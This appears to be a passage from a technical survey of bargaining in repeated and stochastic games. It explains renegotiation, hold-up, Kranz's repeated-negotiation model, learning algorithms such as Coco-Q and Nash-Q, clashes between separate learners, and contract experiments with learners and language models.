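Suppose that effort costs the worker 4 and earns the firm 10. If the worker is due a reward but talks fail, the worker does nothing today, and both expect the reward to be due again tomorrow. A worker with bargaining weight π can therefore expect at most a fraction π of the gain of 6. A worker who shirked gets zero. The cost of effort comes now and the reward begins next period, so the worker makes the effort only if

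(1 − δ) × 4 ≤ δ × 6π.

At δ = 0.8, π must be at least 1/6. If π is 1/10, the worker makes no effort and the joint payoff falls from 6 to zero. The firm would be better off if it could promise not to use its bargaining power, but the two parties could renegotiate any such promise.

With equal weights, the worker exerts effort and gets a payoff from 0 to 3, depending on the history. The threat solution gives the worker 3, the top of this range. It gives a joint payoff of 6 for any discount factor, because a binding contract guarantees both the effort and the pay.

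In the symmetric-looking game from Kohlberg and Neyman, where the threat solution is (2, 1), Miller and Watson's conditions with equal weights allow every division from (1, 2) to (2, 1). As in the static game, player 1 isn't assured of an advantage without commitment, because the players can choose either top and left or bottom and right during a disagreement.

Bargaining in every period can also destroy cooperation. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −2. Without renegotiation, the threat to end cooperation deters defection if δ is at least one third. In a contractual equilibrium with equal weights, the players never cooperate, however patient they are.

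This is because a punishment has to put the offender in a worse bargaining position. The offender would have to cooperate while the other player defects, and would lose 2 by doing so. The offender would do this only for a later reward worth at least 2, which is more than the 1.5 the other player gains. The punishment would therefore weaken the victim's position instead. In Busch and Wen's negotiation game, the existence of extra equilibria depended on a similar comparison of one player's gain with the other's loss.

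Unequal bargaining power sometimes helps by making punishment possible. Suppose the players can fall back on either of two equilibria, one worse than the other for both players. With equal bargaining weights and symmetric payoffs, both equilibria lead to the same equal split, so the worse one is useless as a punishment. If player 1 has all the bargaining power, player 2 gets only its disagreement payoff, so the worse equilibrium punishes player 2. Miller and Watson conjecture in their draft that extremely unequal weights maximise the joint payoff in symmetric games, but they only sketch a proof.

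### The hold-up problem

In a simple example of the hold-up problem without discounting, a seller can invest 70 to create a surplus of 100, which the seller and a buyer will share when they trade. The seller has already spent the 70 when they bargain, so equal bargaining gives each of them 50. The seller doesn't invest because doing so would mean losing 20, even though the investment would produce a net gain of 30 for the two together.

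If a court can verify the investment, a one-period contract solves the problem. The buyer pays 35 when the seller invests, and they later split the 100 equally, so each ends up with 15. The problem remains when the court can't verify the investment, as with effort spent adapting a product to the buyer's needs.

Kranz (2013), in *Relational Contracting, Repeated Negotiations, and Hold-Up*, points out that even this does not make hold-up inevitable. The buyer and the seller can agree informally that the seller will receive 85 after investing. If either then demands more, they don't trade and both get nothing, so neither has a reason to deviate. Hold-up occurs only if they ignore the informal agreement once the seller has invested.

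In Kranz's model, players negotiate from scratch at the start of each period with probability ρ, which he calls the negotiation probability. Otherwise, the existing agreement stands. In new negotiations, a random draw determines who dictates the terms. In the example, each player is equally likely to take the whole 100, so each expects 50.

The informal agreement can promise the seller at most the full 100. The seller's expected income is therefore

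ρ × 50 + (1 − ρ) × 100 = 100 − 50ρ.

This covers the cost of 70 if ρ is at most 0.6. At ρ = 0.3, the seller expects 85 and the buyer 15, so each gains 15 net. Above 0.6, no self-enforcing promise is large enough to make the seller invest.

Kranz also considers a case in which both players can invest. Each investment costs 1 and adds γ to the surplus, where γ is more than 1. Under the agreement, a player who doesn't invest gets nothing, but after new negotiations that player still expects half of the γ that the other's investment created. Both invest only if γ − 1 is at least ργ/2, so ρ can be at most 2(γ − 1)/γ. For γ = 1.5, the limit is two-thirds.

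### New negotiations in stochastic games

Kranz extends this idea to stochastic games with payments. A new agreement can depend only on the current state and on who dictates it. The players must also want to keep it, given that they may renegotiate later. In a repeated negotiation equilibrium, no player who gets to dictate could do better by choosing a different self-enforcing agreement, assuming they would choose it again whenever they dictated in the same state.

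If ρ = 0, the players keep their first agreement, which is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. If ρ = 1 and the game has only one Markov equilibrium, they play that equilibrium. Values in between combine the two. Kranz (2013) proves that such an equilibrium exists when the players have finitely many actions and can randomize. Goldlücke and Kranz later replaced the random dictator with the Nash bargaining solution. Some games have no equilibrium in that version, so they also define a weaker kind that always exists.

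Repeated negotiation doesn't generally lead to the threat solution. In the repeated games of Kranz's 2013 model, the disagreement point combines the worst punishment of player 1 with the worst punishment of player 2, even if the two can't happen together. Like the older rule based on guarantees, this calculation leaves out the payoff a player loses by punishing the other. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game where that rule gives 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 3 each, Kranz's model also gives 3.5 and 2.5 if the players are patient, ρ is low and both are equally likely to dictate.

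The model does support another part of threat theory, its emphasis on payoffs during a dispute rather than after a final separation. Suppose two players can earn 10 together, both get 0 while they disagree, and leaving for good would give them 4 and 0. If ρ = 0 and they are equally likely to dictate, they get 7 and 3, because player 1 can threaten to leave. If ρ is positive and they are very patient, they get 5 each, because player 1 expects 5 from later negotiations and would not leave for 4.

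Kranz's blackmail example shows how a division can depend on commitment to a threat. A target earns 1 per period as long as a blackmailer keeps some evidence secret. Revealing the evidence would permanently leave both with zero, so the threat solution gives each of them 0.5. But if talks failed, the blackmailer would rather keep the evidence secret and bargain again, so this division requires the blackmailer to be committed to the threat for one period.

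In Kranz's model, the blackmailer gets nothing if there is any chance of new negotiations. If the blackmailer could extract even a small payment, the evidence would be worth keeping for the next negotiation. The blackmailer would therefore never reveal it, so the target would have no reason to pay.

In the arming game, the players sign a binding contract before anyone arms, but in Kranz's version of an arms race, they may actually arm. Two countries can buy weapons that are costly to use and bring no direct benefit. If ρ = 0, they can agree to ignore all threats and buy none. If ρ = 1, nobody would use a weapon, because an attack could not affect the next negotiation. For values in between, attacks can be credible as a way to extract a payment, and a weapon also improves a country's position in new negotiations, so one or both countries may buy weapons even though both would prefer an enforceable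 ban.

### How much enforcement the threat solution needs

When players can pay each other, a court needs to enforce only the current period's agreed actions and payments, or the current period's threats if the players fail to agree. A threat needs no enforcement if carrying it out is already in the player's interest, as in the original arming game. If the players can't make payments at the right time, they may also need a contract that covers later periods.

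If a court enforces threats but not agreements, the players know what payoffs they would get after a breakdown, but the joint payoff they can promise each other may be smaller. If it enforces agreements but not threats, they can get the full joint payoff, but their shares may no longer match the threat solution. Without either kind of enforcement, patient players can sometimes cooperate fully, and how they divide the payoff depends on which past behaviour they reward, how often they reopen their agreement and who has the bargaining power when they do.

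## Learning algorithms that compute the solution

So far, the players have known every payoff and every probability of moving between states, but real players often don't. The countries in the lake dispute may not know how much a dirty lake would harm them until they have one. They can still estimate the bargains by trying actions and recording what follows.

### From Q-learning to Coco-Q

Q-learning is a standard method for a single decision-maker who doesn't know the consequences of their actions. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted average payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each period, the learner observes the payoff r and the next state s′, and moves the estimate part of the way towards a new target:

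Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)r + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner doesn't need to know the probabilities of the next states, because likely states appear more often in the targets.

With two players, each estimate must cover a pair of actions, and the players may disagree about which pair is best. Chen and colleagues show that several multiplayer methods differ only in what they use instead of the maximum. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman proposed in 1994 for zero-sum games, uses the minmax value of the next state's table of estimates, and Nash-Q uses the payoffs at a Nash equilibrium of that table.

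Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, use the coco value, so player i's estimate changes as follows:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)rᵢ + δ cocoᵢ(s′)].

Here a is a pair of actions, and cocoᵢ(s′) is player i's coco value in the game whose payoffs are both players' current estimates for s′.

Take the version of the lake dispute in which only the upstream country can pollute and δ = 0.8. The payoffs, with the upstream country's first, are (1.5, 1.5) in a clean year and (1, 0) in a dirty one, or (0, 0) if both countries spend it cleaning the lake. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that α = ½, and that the countries keep one estimate for every case in which they don't both clean a dirty lake. Three of their observations might be:

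1. The lake is dirty and stays dirty. The payoffs are (1, 0), so the target is 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 0). The estimate for leaving the lake dirty becomes (0.1, 0).
2. The lake is clean and the upstream country dumps its waste. The payoffs are (1.5, 1.5), and the coco value of the dirty lake that follows is now (0.1, 0). The target is (0.38, 0.30), and the estimate for dumping becomes (0.19, 0.15).
3. The lake is clean and the upstream country treats its waste, so the lake stays clean. The coco value of a clean lake is (0.19, 0.15) at this point. The target is (0.452, 0.42), and the estimate for treating becomes (0.226, 0.21).

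Treating now has the higher total, 0.436, but dumping gives the upstream country the larger lead, 0.04. The coco value of a clean lake combines this total and this lead and becomes (0.238, 0.198).

These estimates are still far too low. After the countries have updated each estimate 50 times, the estimates are within about 0.01 of the exact bargains, (1.9, 1.1) for a clean lake and (1.7, 0.7) for a dirty one. If the next state were partly random, α would have to shrink over time so that good and bad luck averaged out.

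The upstream country must sometimes dump its waste to learn what the threat is worth, even though it never dumps under the final agreement. This does no harm in a simulation, but in a real dispute the players would have to carry out their threats to learn.

### Why Coco-Q converges and Nash-Q may not

The two players' coco values add up to the largest total in the next state's table, and the difference between them is the minmax value of the difference game. Let Q₊ be the sum of the players' estimates and Q₋ player 1's estimate minus player 2's. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

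Q₊(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q₊(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)(r₁ + r₂) + δ max Q₊(s′)]

Q₋(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q₋(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)(r₁ − r₂) + δ val Q₋(s′)].

The first line is ordinary Q-learning by a planner who maximises the joint payoff. The second is minimax-Q for the difference game. Neither uses the other's estimates, and the contraction argument applies to each, so both converge if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

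Nash-Q is not guaranteed to converge in general, but Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that it does if the tables of estimates that arise during learning meet certain restrictions. They also tested it on two games in which two players move around a grid. The tables broke the restrictions in both games. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has only one set of equilibrium estimates, but sometimes failed in the second, which has three. Even so, players who used Nash-Q were more likely to find a jointly optimal path than players who used single-agent Q-learning.

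One difficulty is that a table can have several equilibria, so the players must agree on which payoff pair to use as the target. In the symmetric-looking game from Kohlberg and Neyman, the equilibrium payoffs are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), but the only coco value is (2, 1).

Equilibrium payoffs can also jump when an estimate changes slightly. In the game from the background section, two players get 3 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting. Suppose a lone defector gets about 3 instead of 5. If the players estimate the defector's payoff at 2.99, cooperation is an equilibrium. If they estimate it at 3.01, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each player's value falls to 1. The target may therefore keep jumping as the estimates fluctuate, whereas the coco value is 3 for each player in both cases.

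*Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) describes a breakup game in which estimated values don't contain enough information to find an equilibrium. Two players take turns to pass or exit, and the game ends when someone exits. The payoffs are (1, −2) if player 1 exits and (2, −1) if player 2 exits. Player 1 wants player 2 to exit, but will exit if player 2 never does. Player 2 wants both to keep passing, but would rather exit than let player 1 exit.

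This game has no stationary equilibrium without randomization, so a learner who always picks the action with the highest estimated value will never settle on an equilibrium.

Coco-Q can solve this game if the players can make payments to each other. Suppose that player 1 moves first, δ = 0.9 and payoffs are discounted totals, because each player is paid only once. The best joint plan is for player 1 to pass and player 2 to exit, which gives a total of 0.9. Player 1 can secure a lead of 3 by threatening to exit at once. Player 1 therefore gets (0.9 + 3)/2 = 1.95 and player 2 gets −1.05. To reach this division, player 2 exits and makes a payment to player 1 worth 0.15 at the start of the game.

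### Two extensions to larger groups

With three or more players, a single lead no longer describes the contest between them. Chen and colleagues extend the method in two ways, which they call HS-S and Coco-S in the 2026 version of their paper. (HS stands for Harsanyi–Shapley.)

HS-S is Kohlberg and Neyman's solution for larger groups, with a zero-sum stochastic game for each way of splitting the players. Coco-S instead applies Kohlberg and Neyman's formula to the current estimates in every state, as Coco-Q does. Threats last forever in HS-S but only one period in Coco-S, after which all the players bargain again. This can change the division, as in the example of the neighbours' construction project.

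Chen and colleagues give a simple example with δ = 0.5. Nobody earns anything in the first state. Player 1 can move the game permanently to a second state, in which players 1 and 3 each get 1 per period and player 2 loses 2. In discounted totals, the values in the first state are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 1.33 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| Coco-S | 1.25 | −1.75 | 0.50 |

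The difference comes from the conflict between player 3 and the other two. Players 1 and 2 threaten to stay in the first state, where player 3 earns nothing. If the threat lasts forever, neither side comes out ahead. The threat is weaker if it lasts one period, because player 3 can then expect to get more from the bargain that follows than the other two combined.

Generalised Q-learning can compute HS-S, because each part is either a planner's problem or a zero-sum game. When the paper first appeared in 2023, it was unclear whether Coco-S always had a single solution or whether repeated updates would find it. The usual contraction proof does not work for Coco-S.

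The 2026 version proves that a solution always exists and that it is unique in games with three players and two states. For other games with three or more players, the uniqueness proof needs a further condition, which Chen and colleagues checked numerically for games with up to four players and eight states. They conjecture that the condition always holds. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that repeated updates will reach the solution, but in their experiments the updates converged from several starting points.

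### Experiments on grid games

Sodomka and colleagues compared the strategies from Coco-Q with those from earlier multiplayer methods on a set of examples. Chen and colleagues generalised the usual two-player grid games to three or four players. In their games, a player loses 1 for each move and 0.1 for waiting. Reaching a goal usually earns 100, and the game ends as soon as anyone reaches one.

In a game called Coordination, players A, B and C have to pass one another to reach separate goals, and B starts closest. In Friend-or-Foe, A, B and C have goals worth 1,000 three steps away, while D is two steps from a shared goal worth 100. If the others head for their own goals, D can end the game before they arrive. The table shows what the players earn before side payments and what they have after them:

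| Game and player | Before payments | HS-S | Coco-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: A and C, each | 94.0 | 62.0 | 49.8 |
| Coordination: B | 97.6 | 161.6 | 185.9 |
| Friend-or-Foe: A, B and C, each | 997.0 | 780.6 | 901.0 |
| Friend-or-Foe: D | 97.9 | 747.2 | 385.8 |

In Coordination, A and C pay B to wait while they pass each other. In Friend-or-Foe, the three players other than D start one step from the shared goal, so D first has to pay them to move away. They then pay D about 998 not to end the game early. HS-S and Coco-S give the same second payment, but the first is 349 under HS-S and about 711 under Coco-S. D can't affect the outcome in the first step, and Coco-S accounts only for threats that last one step.

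Chen and colleagues find the step-by-step payments from Coco-S easier to interpret than those from HS-S. In the first step of Coordination, B receives 15.2 for waiting under Coco-S but pays 0.2 under HS-S.

The experiments also included correlated-Q, which values the next state at a correlated equilibrium, where a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Correlated-Q failed to converge in most of the games. It did converge in Prisoners, where four players can go either to their own goals or to a shared one in the middle. All four raced for the shared goal, so each had a one-in-four chance of winning and an average payoff of 24. With HS-S or Coco-S, side payments led them to cooperate and earn more.

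This comparison doesn't show that HS-S and Coco-S learn better, because their players could make payments under an agreement and the correlated-Q players could not. Chen and colleagues also gave every method the rules and solved the game by repeated calculation, so the experiments don't measure how much experience a learner would need.

Because the number of coalitions doubles with each additional player, Chen and colleagues also tried estimating the values from a random sample of coalitions. With 12 players, they drew 3,000 samples, whereas the exact calculation uses all 4,096 coalitions. Sampling cut the running time of HS-S from 160 to 101 seconds and that of Coco-S from 386 to 240 seconds. The largest errors averaged 0.33 for HS-S and 0.13 for Coco-S, in a game where players got 1 or −2 per period in the final state.

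Sampling should save more in larger groups, since the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of players. However, each sampled coalition still requires solving a zero-sum game. If 30 players have two actions each, a single state has more than a billion action combinations.

### Solving games without payments

Coco-Q needs only a total and a lead for each state because payments let the players divide the total in any way. Without payments, an algorithm must also track which divisions are possible. Mac Dermed and Isbell therefore store a feasible set for every state instead of a pair of values, building on an exact method by Murray and Gordon.

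Their algorithm doesn't learn from experience, but plans with known payoffs and transition probabilities. It starts with a set for each state that is large enough to contain every possible pair of payoffs. Each round then has three steps:

1. For each pair of actions, average the sets for the possible next states, discount the result and add the current payoffs.
2. Combine the results for all pairs of actions, and remove any payoffs that the players couldn't reach in equilibrium.
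3. Enclose what remains in a simpler shape with a limited number of sides.

The sets shrink from round to round, and the algorithm stops when none changes by more than a chosen amount ε. No player can then gain more than ε/(1 − δ) in total discounted payoff by deviating from the final plan, and any exact equilibrium that is better than this plan for one player is worse for another.

The user chooses which plans count as equilibria, how the players punish deviations and which bargaining solution they apply, such as the Nash bargaining solution. If the players can sign binding contracts, the second step removes nothing, and the algorithm approximates the feasible sets F(s) used in the recursive solution.

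For the breakup game with δ = 0.9 and player 1 moving first, the final set is a triangle with corners (1, −0.5), (1, −2) and (1.8, −0.9). Player 1 can threaten to exit immediately, which makes (1, −2) the disagreement point. The product of gains is then largest at (1.8, −0.9), where player 2 exits on its first turn. Player 2 gets 0.15 more than when the players can make payments, because player 1 can't also demand money.

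The players bargain only once in this method, after the algorithm has found the feasible sets. The result therefore resembles Kohlberg and Neyman's threats for the whole game more than the recursive solution, in which later bargains affect today's disagreement point. An algorithm for the recursive solution would have to solve a bargaining problem in every state in each round. Without payments, some games have several solutions, so the algorithm's result could depend on the starting guess.

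Mac Dermed and Isbell also tested the algorithm on randomly generated games. In one with 100 states, two players and two actions per player, the algorithm finished fastest with 12-sided shapes. It occasionally failed to converge with six-sided shapes, the coarsest tested, but always converged with the others, although the theory guarantees convergence only for much finer shapes. Running time grows in proportion to the number of states, but the calculations become impractical beyond about 15 combinations of actions per state, which limits the method to four players at most.

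### What the players have to share

To run Coco-Q, each player must observe the other's payoffs as well as actions. Both players must also follow the same procedure, because players with different estimates could disagree about what they owe each other. Alan Kuhnle, Jeffrey Richley and Darleen Perez-Lavin avoid this problem in the 2023 version of Chen and colleagues' paper by having a central algorithm do the calculations. They leave learning by separate players and learning with incomplete information to future work.

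Players who have to report their own payoffs may not do so truthfully. Suppose player 1 hides one unit of what it earns from the best joint plan. The reported total falls by one unit and the lead stays the same, so player 1 loses only half a unit of its share and keeps the whole hidden unit.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) introduces a method for zero-sum games and games in which all players have the same payoffs. Without any central calculation, each player uses local observations to keep two sets of estimates: a fast one for immediate payoffs and transitions, and a slow one for long-term values.

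Coco-Q splits a bargaining game into problems of these two kinds, so the two approaches might be combined. But the players would have to share their payoffs, since player 1 can't calculate its payoff in the difference game without knowing player 2's payoff in the original game.

As a game grows, a table with an entry for every state and combination of actions soon becomes too big to store. Programmers often replace such tables with neural networks. For two players, they could train one network on the joint payoff and another on the difference game, but the convergence proofs for tables would no longer apply.

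All the methods with payments also assume that someone enforces the agreed actions and payments. In the lake dispute, the learned bargain requires the downstream country to pay 0.4 in every clean year. Coco-Q calculates this amount but doesn't test whether the country would pay it, or whether either country would have agreed to use Coco-Q.

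## Players who learn while they bargain

Coco-Q works only if the players' estimates match. If they learn separately, even small differences between their estimates can stop them from reaching an agreement.

### When estimates clash

Suppose the players can make payments and both know the joint payoff V, but neither knows player 1's lead D exactly. Player 1 overestimates the lead by e₁ and player 2 underestimates it by e₂. (A negative number means an error in the other direction.) Both players demand what the threat solution would give them if their own estimate were right, so player 1 demands (V + D + e₁)/2 and player 2 demands (V − D + e₂)/2. Together they demand

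V + (e₁ + e₂)/2.

The demands exceed the joint payoff by (e₁ + e₂)/2, so they clash whenever e₁ + e₂ is positive. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, this happens half the time. More experience makes the errors smaller but doesn't make clashes less common.

It doesn't make them less harmful either. In the version of the lake dispute in which only the upstream country can pollute and δ = 0.8, the bargains are (1.9, 1.1) for a clean lake and (1.7, 0.7) for a dirty one. If the demands clash over a clean lake, the upstream country dumps its waste, and next year the countries bargain over a dirty lake. Even if they agree then, their payoffs are (1.66, 0.86), so each loses 0.24, which is as bad as losing 80% of one year's income. The loss is the same whether the demands were 0.1 too high or 0.01.

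A player can reduce the risk of a clash by demanding less. Suppose the upstream country knows the correct division, but the downstream country's demand is wrong by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. Each country gets only what it demands, so anything left unclaimed is lost. If the upstream country demands its full 1.9, the demands clash half the time and it gets 1.78 on average. Its best demand is 1.83, which cuts the risk of a clash to 15% and raises its average payoff to about 1.80.

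The downstream country gains more from this, although it makes all the mistakes. Its average payoff rises from about 0.96 to 1.05. If it notices that the upstream country is leaving a margin, it can also start demanding more.

### Bargaining by precedent

Players can also learn from past bargains how much to demand, without estimating D. Young (1993), in *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, studied two populations whose members meet in pairs and play Nash's demand game. Each player looks at a sample of earlier demands from the other side and makes the demand that would have done best against them. Players occasionally make a random demand by mistake. As mistakes become rare, the players spend most of their time at a single division close to the Nash bargaining solution.

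Suppose the players divide 100 cents and have settled on 80 for one side and 20 for the other. Some players on the side that gets 20 mistakenly demand 21. A player who usually gets 80 and sees these demands may ask for 79 to be safe. This gives up 1/80 of their share, so it is worthwhile if at least 1 in 80 of the sampled demands is too high. A player who usually gets 20 gives up 1/20 of their share by conceding a cent, so they concede only if at least 1 in 20 is too high. Mistakes therefore tend to move the players towards equality. At 50–50, either side concedes only if at least 1 in 50 is too high, so mistakes are least likely to change this division.

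Players who look at a larger sample need to see more mistakes before they concede. If one side looks at twice as many past demands as the other, it ends up with two-thirds of the pie. The outcome also depends on the kind of mistakes players make. In a related game, both sides name a complete division and must name the same one. Random mistakes in that game lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but mistakes in which players only ask for more lead to the Nash solution.

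Young's result shows that players with little foresight can reach the Nash bargaining solution, though this may take a very long time if mistakes are rare. The disagreement payoffs in his model are fixed, so the players have no threats to choose. The same reasoning applies to gains over any other fixed disagreement point, but it doesn't explain how players would learn which threats to make.

### Finding out what a threat is worth

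Learning about a threat by carrying it out, as in Coco-Q, can be expensive. Suppose that in a dirty year the upstream country earns 1 more than the downstream country on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The countries would need 25 dirty years to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1, and 100 for a standard error of 0.05. Each dirty year costs them 2 in joint income.

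Players lose less if they learn in simulation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested learners that practise both cooperation and punishment before they meet their opponents. The learners cooperate at first and switch to punishment when they detect that the other player has stopped cooperating. However, these punishments minimise the opponent's payoff without regard to the punisher's own. To find Nash threats, the learners would have to practise the difference game instead.

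They would also need an accurate simulator that includes the other player's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that separate developers may not have identical simulators and that people may not disclose their preferences honestly.

In the lake dispute, suppose the upstream country claims to earn 1.5 in a dirty year when it really earns 1. Its apparent lead rises from 1 to 1.5 when the lake is dirty, and from 0.8 to 1.2 when the lake is clean. The upstream country would then get 2.1 instead of 1.9 for keeping the lake clean. Because the agreement keeps the lake clean, the downstream country never sees what its neighbour earns in a dirty year, and could test the claim only by letting the talks fail.

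### Values that change as the players learn

While both players are still learning and renegotiating, the bargains they can expect after a breakdown keep changing, so what a player learned from an earlier breakdown may no longer be true.

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, solve this problem for zero-sum games. Each player sees only the current state and their own payoffs, and may not know that they have an opponent. Like the actor-dual-critic method, theirs combines fast and slow estimates. Each player updates the estimated values of their own actions quickly, so that these reflect the opponent's current strategy. They update the estimated value of each state slowly, so that continuation values stay nearly constant while the players adjust their actions.

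Sayin and colleagues prove that the estimated values converge to the true values of the game under two main conditions: the players can always get from any state to any other whatever they do, and they reduce their experimentation at a suitable rate. If they can reach some states only through certain actions, they have to keep experimenting, and the estimates end up close to the true values. The theory agreed with 20 simulation runs of a game with five states, three actions per player in each state and a discount factor of 0.6.

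Bargainers who shared their payoffs could learn D by using this method on the difference game, but they would have to carry out threats repeatedly. The arming game never returns to state A after player 1 arms, so in that game they would have only one chance.

Results for games that aren't zero-sum are much more limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which ensures that Nash-Q converges. In the first, every table of estimates has a pair of actions that is best for both players, so they have nothing to bargain over. In the second, every table has an equilibrium at which neither player would lose if the other deviated, and both players always use it. Mutual defection can be such an equilibrium, so players can meet this condition without learning to cooperate.

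There appears to be no theorem showing that separate learners reach the threat solution in general stochastic games when they choose their own threats, learn the payoffs and keep renegotiating.

### Teaching the other side to concede

Sayin and colleagues also show that a player who uses their method learns the best response to an opponent whose strategy settles down. This is usually a strength, but in bargaining an opponent can exploit it. If player 1 demands 90% every time, a player 2 who uses the method will learn that 10% is the most they can get and accept it.

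Young's players are vulnerable in a similar way, because they respond only to past demands. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, note that a player could therefore do better by responding to what the other player is about to do.

In the reputation model, a rational player 2 resists an excessive demand because player 1 may be bluffing and soon concede. A learner could likewise refuse to adapt to stubborn opponents, but it would then hold out even against an opponent whose position really is strong. If each player tries to teach the other to concede, both may hold out forever.

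### Different ideas about the right division

Players with perfect estimates can still make incompatible demands if they use different bargaining solutions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide a pie, where the first agent's utility equals its share and the second's equals the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first agent about 66.7% of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 61.8%. If the first agent uses the Nash solution and the second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand about 66.7% and 38.2%, which add up to 104.9% of the pie.

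The two solutions coincide when players can make payments, but the players may still differ about the disagreement point. In the symmetric-looking game from Kohlberg and Neyman, player 1 demands 2 of the 3 available if he uses the threat solution, while player 2 demands 1.5 if she uses the older rule, which is based on what each player can guarantee.

Stastny and colleagues studied such conflicts between learners. In one of their games, the players get (4, 1) if both choose the first action, (2, 2) if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first action maximises the total payoff, the second maximises the smaller payoff, and tossing a coin to decide which action both will take maximises the product of their expected payoffs. All three principles are reasonable, but the players need to use the same one.

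If the players follow different equilibria, neither can get more than the smaller of their own payoffs in the two equilibria. Otherwise, that player would have had a reason to deviate from one of them. In this game, player 1 can get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and they may get much less.

The experiments included LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method in which a learner considers how a change in its own strategy would affect the opponent's next update. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can cooperate or defect, LOLA learners cooperated even with partners they had not trained with. In the game above, separate training runs led to different efficient outcomes, and learners from different runs often failed to coordinate.

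Stastny and colleagues also used a game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. The players can collect some coins only by working together, which gives the largest total but benefits one player more. A player can collect other coins alone. The researchers trained some learners to maximise the total and others to limit inequality as well. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and a score of 1 was the best possible result by at least one of these standards:

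| First learner | Second learner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | Maximises the total | 0.82 |
| Limits inequality | Limits inequality | 0.95 |
| Maximises the total | Limits inequality | 0.12 |
| Limits inequality | Maximises the total | 0.92 |

The score of 0.12 probably arose because the second learner collected coins alone to make up for its smaller share, and the first punished this as defection. When the learners swapped principles, each apparently asked for no more than the other was willing to give, as when e₁ + e₂ is negative.

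The researchers then tried learners that accept both principles and switch when they notice that the other player is using a different one. Making one learner flexible raised the lowest score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which learner was flexible. But a flexible learner ends up following an inflexible player's principle, so a player who knows this may prefer to be inflexible.

### Learners who can sign contracts

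In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learners agree on payments before a game starts. One player proposes a contract that specifies payments for certain actions or states, and any other player can veto it. If all accept, the payments are automatic, but each player still chooses their own actions.

In their example, two prisoners get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Each then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

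Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the joint payoff if only one player can make a proposal and contracts can be detailed enough. The proposer keeps the whole gain, because the others accept any contract that is as good for them as rejecting it. The contract can reward or punish actions, but the players can't commit in advance to harmful actions in case of rejection.

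In the lake dispute, the upstream country has no reason of its own to dump its waste into a clean lake. The countries can therefore get 1.5 each without a contract, and no contract can increase the total. The threat solution gives 1.9 and 1.1 because it assumes the upstream country is committed to dumping if the talks fail.

If several players can make proposals, the equilibria may no longer maximise the joint payoff. A player may first steer the game to a state where they would lose less by rejecting another player's proposal, even if this reduces the joint payoff. Players have a similar incentive in the arming game, but there they only need to threaten to arm.

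The experiments covered five games with 2, 4 or 8 learners and five runs of each. The games included a prisoner's dilemma, one about cleaning a polluted river, and one in which cars can make way for an ambulance. The researchers designed one kind of contract for each game in advance and left only the size of the payment open. In the river game, for example, the others could pay a player up to 0.2 for each piece of rubbish the player removed.

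Standard learning methods worked well in the simpler games but often settled on poor contracts in the river game with 4 or 8 players. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the learners practised under randomly chosen contracts. The learners then kept those strategies fixed and learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, they did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the joint payoff in nearly all the complex games. This shows that separate learners can find good agreements within a suitable menu, but it doesn't show that they would divide the gains as the threat solution does.

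### Contracts between language models

Language models can read the rules of a game, so they don't have to discover them by trial and error. Experiments with these models test how well they reason about agreements, not whether they would reach one by learning from earlier games.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play against copies of themselves. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the right colour for each move. One player has only red chips and the other only blue, except that each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The players can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they may break these promises.

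Across 80 boards, contracts enforced by a program raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the 40 boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

The threat solution would favour the stronger player. If that player can take a shortest route alone, it scores 70 without an agreement and the weaker player scores 0. Together they can score 140, so with unlimited payments the threat solution would give the stronger player 105 and the weaker player 35. But on these unequal boards, 49% of the contracts had both players pay for the same number of squares. When contracts transferred points instead, the terms were often much less equal, and on 39% of the boards only one player received points from the other. The type of contract therefore seems to affect how far the models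 use a stronger position.

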